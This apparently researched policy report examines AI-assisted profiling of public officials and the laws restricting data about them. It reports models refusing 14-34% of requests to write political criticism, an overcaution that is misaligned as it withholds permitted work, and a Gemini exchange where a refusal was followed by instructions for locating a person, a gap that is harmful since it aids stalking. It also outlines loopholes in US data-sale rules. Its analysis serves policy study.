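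*The Dictatorship Eval* comes closest to testing how models respond to requests to profile officials. It gives different models authoritarian requests, such as helping to build a mass surveillance system or using a company's data to find and target its critics. Because these are requests for a system of repression, they do not show how a model would respond to a request for a character study of one legislator.

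In EPIC's *Dear Chatbots, Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing*, a researcher at the privacy group describes asking Google's Gemini 3 Flash for a person's home address. Gemini refused, but its answer to the next question included instructions for physically locating someone. This suggests that a refusal can depend on how narrowly a model interprets the danger, though one conversation cannot establish how often this happens.

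The academic experiments offer some indirect evidence about what models refuse. Commercial models guessed Reddit users' income and location, scored strangers' personalities and wrote phishing emails for researchers. The models did a good deal of profiling when the request looked like research or ordinary text analysis, but most of these studies measured accuracy, not refusals.

### When refusals protect the powerful

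Reporters and researchers also compile dossiers on officials. An investigation into a minister's undeclared property may require a list of relatives, companies, debts and old associates, roughly what a blackmailer would want. If models refuse such work, reporters and researchers lose a useful tool, while intelligence services can use a private model instead.

There is evidence of a related problem in political writing. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models, accessed through Google's and Microsoft's standard services, refused an average of 34% of requests about countries with restrictive governments and 14% of requests about countries with permissive ones.

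These rates are for writing critical flyers, so they do not carry over directly to profiling. But they show that models can be most cautious where criticism is already most dangerous. A reporter in such a country may also be less able than the government to run a good model privately.

Anthropic exempts journalism from its surveillance rules unless the journalism serves a banned purpose. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* describes an earlier change to its political rules that allowed legitimate research but kept the restrictions on profiling. OpenAI's policy has no explicit exception for reporters or academics. Read literally, its ban on classifying people by their traits could cover studies in which volunteers let GPT-4 score their personalities.

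A written exception for journalists does not help a model identify who is one. If the model accepts every user's claim to be a journalist, an intelligence officer can use the exception too, but journalists gain little from it if the model rejects all such claims. A company could avoid some of this problem by refusing only the most intrusive requests, such as those for a home address or a relative's medical history, because most reporting on an official's public conduct does not need that information.

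Companies could also verify reporters in advance. Anthropic already lets cybersecurity and life sciences users apply for adjusted safeguards. But a reporter investigating a government that buys an AI company's services may not want to tell that company who they are or what they are working on.

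## Laws that restrict personal data about officials

An operator who runs a private model can ignore AI companies' rules but still needs information about the people they want to profile. American laws mostly control who may buy or publish certain facts, such as home addresses and location histories. European law also covers inferences drawn from those facts. Neither American nor European law prevents a foreign intelligence service from obtaining a politician's speeches.

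### The American rule on bulk data

The broadest American restriction is the Department of Justice's rule *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), which mostly took effect in April 2025. It limits deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to Americans' sensitive data. The compliance guide to the department's *Data Security Program* (2025) lists coercion, blackmail and the targeting of political figures among the ways these countries could use the data. In 2023, researchers at Duke University bought such data on American service members from brokers for as little as 12 cents a person.

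The ban on sales covers those governments and "covered persons". These include foreign companies that are based in one of the six countries or at least half owned by one, foreigners who mainly live there, and foreigners who work for such a company or government. GoLaxy would qualify automatically because it is based in Beijing. An American firm may sell to other foreigners only if the contract forbids resale to the six countries. The firm must report any suspected breach within 14 days.

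A company can break the rule without thinking of itself as a data broker, for example by knowingly putting trackers in its app that pass users' data to a Chinese firm.

For most data, the rule applies only above a minimum volume, counted over twelve months.

| Type of data | Minimum volume |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face or voice prints | 1,000 people |
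| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Personal identifiers linked to one another | 100,000 people |

A seller cannot get around these limits by removing names or by splitting a large file into small batches for the same buyer. But each seller's sales to a buyer are counted separately. A Chinese company could buy bank records on 9,000 people from each of two unconnected brokers and have records on 18,000, although neither sale reached 10,000. The purchases would be illegal if the parties had arranged them this way to evade the rule.

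No minimum volume applies to data linked to the federal government. This category includes precise locations at listed sensitive sites, such as military installations, and any sensitive data that a seller markets as being about current federal employees or contractors, former senior officials, or people who left government recently. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Recent former employees or contractors* defines "recent" as within the past two years.

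### A sale the rule blocks and one it does not reach

Suppose an American broker advertises the location histories and credit-card debts of 400 "government employees", and a company in Shanghai wants to buy them. The sale would be illegal because of how the broker labels the data, even though 400 people is far below the number usually needed for the rule to apply. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Government-related data* (2025) lists the phrase "government employees" as an example of marketing that triggers the rule.

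The rule would not apply if the company instead bought the speeches, votes and press interviews of 400 senior officials, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) excludes data that is lawfully available in government records or widely distributed media. The company could then use a language model to turn this material into 400 psychological profiles the same day.

It could probably buy the finished profiles too. According to the frequently asked questions in the Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025), the rule does not cover inferences on their own. For instance, it may cover a hotel bill as financial data, but not the inference that the guest is interested in business travel. The seller would have to leave out any record of psychological treatment, which counts as health data.

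The rule also depends heavily on how the seller describes the data. If the broker sold data on the same 400 people's debts without mentioning their jobs, the sale would fall below the minimum, even if the buyer could match the names to a staff directory. This gap matters more now that language models make such matching easier.

The stricter protection covers only people linked to the federal government, so state officials do not get it. The fake consulting firm that OpenAI found was drafting offers to state officials. It is less clear whether an elected member of Congress counts as a federal "employee".

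The rule generally does not restrict sales between Americans. A foreign intelligence service that bought data through an American front company would violate the ban on evasion, but the broker might have no reason to suspect that the buyer was a front.

### The 2024 act and how agencies have enforced it

Congress had already passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act in 2024, which bars data brokers from making Americans' sensitive data available to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to companies those countries control. The Act covers more kinds of data than the Justice Department's rule, including private messages and photographs. However, it applies only to brokers that sell data they did not collect themselves, and it does not expressly address resale through a middleman.

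Enforcement started slowly. In mid-2025, Morrison Foerster's *FTC Looks to Leverage PADFAA Enforcement* reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, had not publicly brought a case. In February 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to data brokers, which it did not name (FTC, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *FTC Cautions Data Brokers Against Sharing With China, Russia* (2026) reported that there were 13 letters and that they concerned products that revealed who served in the armed forces. The letters may change the brokers' behaviour, but they are not findings that anyone sold data to an adversary.

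Until July 2025, the Justice Department did not prioritize civil enforcement of its own rule against companies that were trying in good faith to comply. Venable's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes* (2026) reports that private lawyers are also testing lawsuits based on the rules about foreign transfers. It also describes a California system, open since January 2026, through which residents, including officials, can ask registered data brokers to delete their data.

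### Removing officials' addresses

Other laws are meant to hide where officials live. In 2020 a disgruntled lawyer found the New Jersey home of Esther Salas, a federal judge, through people-search websites and killed her son, Daniel Anderl. Salas later said the lawyer had a complete dossier on her family.

Congress passed the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act in 2022. It bars data brokers from knowingly trading in federal judges' home addresses, personal phone numbers and similar details. Judges can also demand that other businesses remove these details from the internet within 72 hours. The act exempts news reporting and other speech on matters of public concern.

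New Jersey's Daniel's Law protects judges, prosecutors, police officers and their immediate families. A protected person must ask a company to stop disclosing a home address or unlisted phone number, and the company then has ten days to comply. Few people have time to write to hundreds of companies, so a firm called Atlas Data Privacy sends the requests for them. Atlas had about 19,000 subscribers, according to a federal appeals court opinion reproduced by the New Jersey Courts. Subscribers assign their legal claims to Atlas, which sues companies that ignore the requests and shares any damages with them. Damages are at least $1,000 per violation, so a company that ignored one request from every subscriber could owe about $19 million.

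Legislators have much less protection, because neither the federal act nor New Jersey's list was written for them. In June 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota state legislator, and her husband at their home. Investigators said the suspect had listed people-search sites in his notebooks. Later that year Senator Ron Wyden proposed a bill to extend protection to all Americans and, as a fallback, another to cover lawmakers and their staff, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked both.

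### Free speech and accountability

The First Amendment generally protects people who publish true information, including addresses. Reporters also have good reasons to look up where officials live. A council member may live outside the district she represents, or a police chief may own a house he could not have bought on his salary.

A court struck down West Virginia's version of Daniel's Law because of these objections. The law covered judges, prosecutors, public defenders and police officers, including retired ones, according to the text quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Strikes Down W.Va. "Doxing" Law* (2025). The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objected in its *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation* (2026) that the law had no exemption for news reporting and could deter journalists from investigating officials.

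A federal district court struck down the provision in August 2025. It applied strict scrutiny, under which a law must serve a compelling purpose and restrict no more speech than necessary. *West Virginia's Daniel's Law Held Facially Unconstitutional* (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025) explains that the law failed because a company could owe damages even if no one had asked it to stop and it didn't know it was doing anything wrong.

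A federal appeals court struck down West Virginia's law restricting personal data about officials on 27 October 2026 (Smalley, 2026, *Court strikes down West Virginia law*). The judges stressed that the law differed from those in more than a dozen other states, so the ruling does not automatically invalidate the others.

New Jersey's Daniel's Law is stronger on notice but has the same weakness on knowledge. A federal judge upheld it but, according to the law firm Klein Moynihan Turco, thought it would probably be unconstitutional if it made companies liable regardless of fault. The appeals court reviewing his decision asked New Jersey's highest court what the law required. Clark Hill's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel’s Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement* (2026) reports that the state court answered on 12 August 2026 that people seeking actual damages need not prove the defendant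 had any particular state of mind.

First Amendment experts quoted in Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* thought this probably meant the end of the law. The federal appeals court had not decided by September, when it refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the lawsuits, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*.

The privacy group EPIC objects that technology companies get whole laws struck down because of a remote chance that a few applications would be unconstitutional. Courts can instead rule on particular applications of a law. In April 2026, a federal court upheld New Jersey's law as applied to political fundraising firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026).

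A New Jersey case provides the best answer to the objection that these laws weaken accountability. Reporter Charlie Kratovil discovered that New Brunswick's police director lived about two hours away in Cape May, and wanted to publish the address. In 2025 the state's highest court ruled that he could report the town but not the street address, so readers could still learn that the director lived far from the city he policed. This compromise would work less well for a story about an expensive house, because other people would need the address to check the reporter's work.

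### What European law covers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader than the American laws because it covers public data and inferences. It defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour or reliability. Using a model to estimate a politician's anxiety from her speeches would fit that definition.

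The GDPR allows psychological profiling of a politician only if the profiler has a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the politician's own. The profiler must also usually tell the politician about the profile and let her object. A lobbyist could therefore break the law by profiling her in secret, even if doing so openly would have been legal. Journalists have broader freedom under exemptions in national law.

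Stricter rules apply to data about political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these rules also cover data from which a person's sexual orientation can be inferred. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which officials' declarations were published online, including the names of their partners, from which readers could infer an official's sexual orientation.

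There is an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves. It would cover a minister's party politics, but probably not an illness that a model inferred from her speeches, because giving a speech is not the same as disclosing an illness.

Since October 2025 another EU regulation has restricted the targeting of online political advertising. Advertisers may not use profiles based on sensitive data such as political opinions. They may use other personal data only if they collected it from the person and have that person's explicit consent. These rules would bar them from using Aleksandr Kogan's scores for the friends of his app's users. But the regulation covers only advertising, so it would not apply to a private message to one official.

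Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use deceptive or manipulative techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to choose something they otherwise wouldn't have, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover an AI persona that used an invented threat to frighten a legislator into resigning, but almost certainly not a flattering email that persuaded her to accept a meeting.

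The act also bans systems that harmfully exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. These could include severe poverty, but not a personality trait such as vanity. Another ban covers deducing political opinions from biometric data such as faces, but the text of a speech is not biometric data. So the AI Act does not forbid inferring a politician's personality from speeches either. It also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, so an intelligence service's own profiling tool may fall outside the act.

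In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and loosening some GDPR rules for AI developers. The proposals would not lift the ban on manipulation or add one on inferring personality from text.

The GDPR is difficult to enforce against foreign companies, and a foreign government would be even harder to fine. The law applies to foreign organisations that monitor people's behaviour in the EU. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million for building a database of faces from the internet. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

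### The inputs that operators used

The table compares these laws with the four steps of profiling.

| Law | Collection | Linking | Inference | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bulk-data rule and 2024 act | Limit sales to adversary countries | Limit sales of some identifiers | No limit | No limit |
| US judicial privacy laws | Remove home addresses and phone numbers | Remove one way to tell namesakes apart | No limit | No limit |
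| GDPR | Requires a legal basis | Requires a legal basis | Stricter for health and political opinions | Limits important automated decisions |
| AI Act | Bans mass scraping of faces for recognition databases | No limit for text | Bans some inferences from biometric data | Bans some harmful manipulation |

The American laws would have made little difference to the known operations because, as far as the published accounts show, none of the operators relied on data from an American broker. GoLaxy collected public posts, the users who profiled cardinals and Tibetan exiles took much of their material from social media, and the fake consulting firm used LinkedIn. Officials could publish less on such sites, but their speeches and votes have to stay public.

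Other operators used data that was not for sale. The contractor in the Syrian case copied messages from WhatsApp groups, and the Iranian opposition group's operators tricked an activist's contacts into talking. Laws on data brokers also do not restrict a government that already holds the records, as in Mali, where the intelligence service could use phone records and the national biometric register.

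Personal data about officials can also be stolen. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that exported whole mailboxes and secretly copied WhatsApp conversations. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. The operators also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used stolen guest records and data from guests' devices to choose further targets. Hacking is already a crime almost everywhere, and asking a data broker to delete an official's records does not recover data that hackers have stolen.

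In theory, the GDPR is the law that best fits the files on 18 members of the European Parliament, because it covers secret profiling even when the sources are public. But Anthropic linked that work to officials in the United Arab Emirates, whom a European regulator can't reach in practice. A court can reach the contracts and bank accounts of a private firm, such as the Swiss one that the UAE allegedly hired earlier, but regulators have no such target when a lone operator uses a chatbot.

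The bulk-data rule could do more to prevent blackmail than to prevent psychological profiling. A model can assess an official's temperament, however poorly, from a public speech, but the speech is unlikely to reveal gambling debts or regular visits to a clinic. Those facts appear in payment records and location data, which governments can stop brokers from selling.
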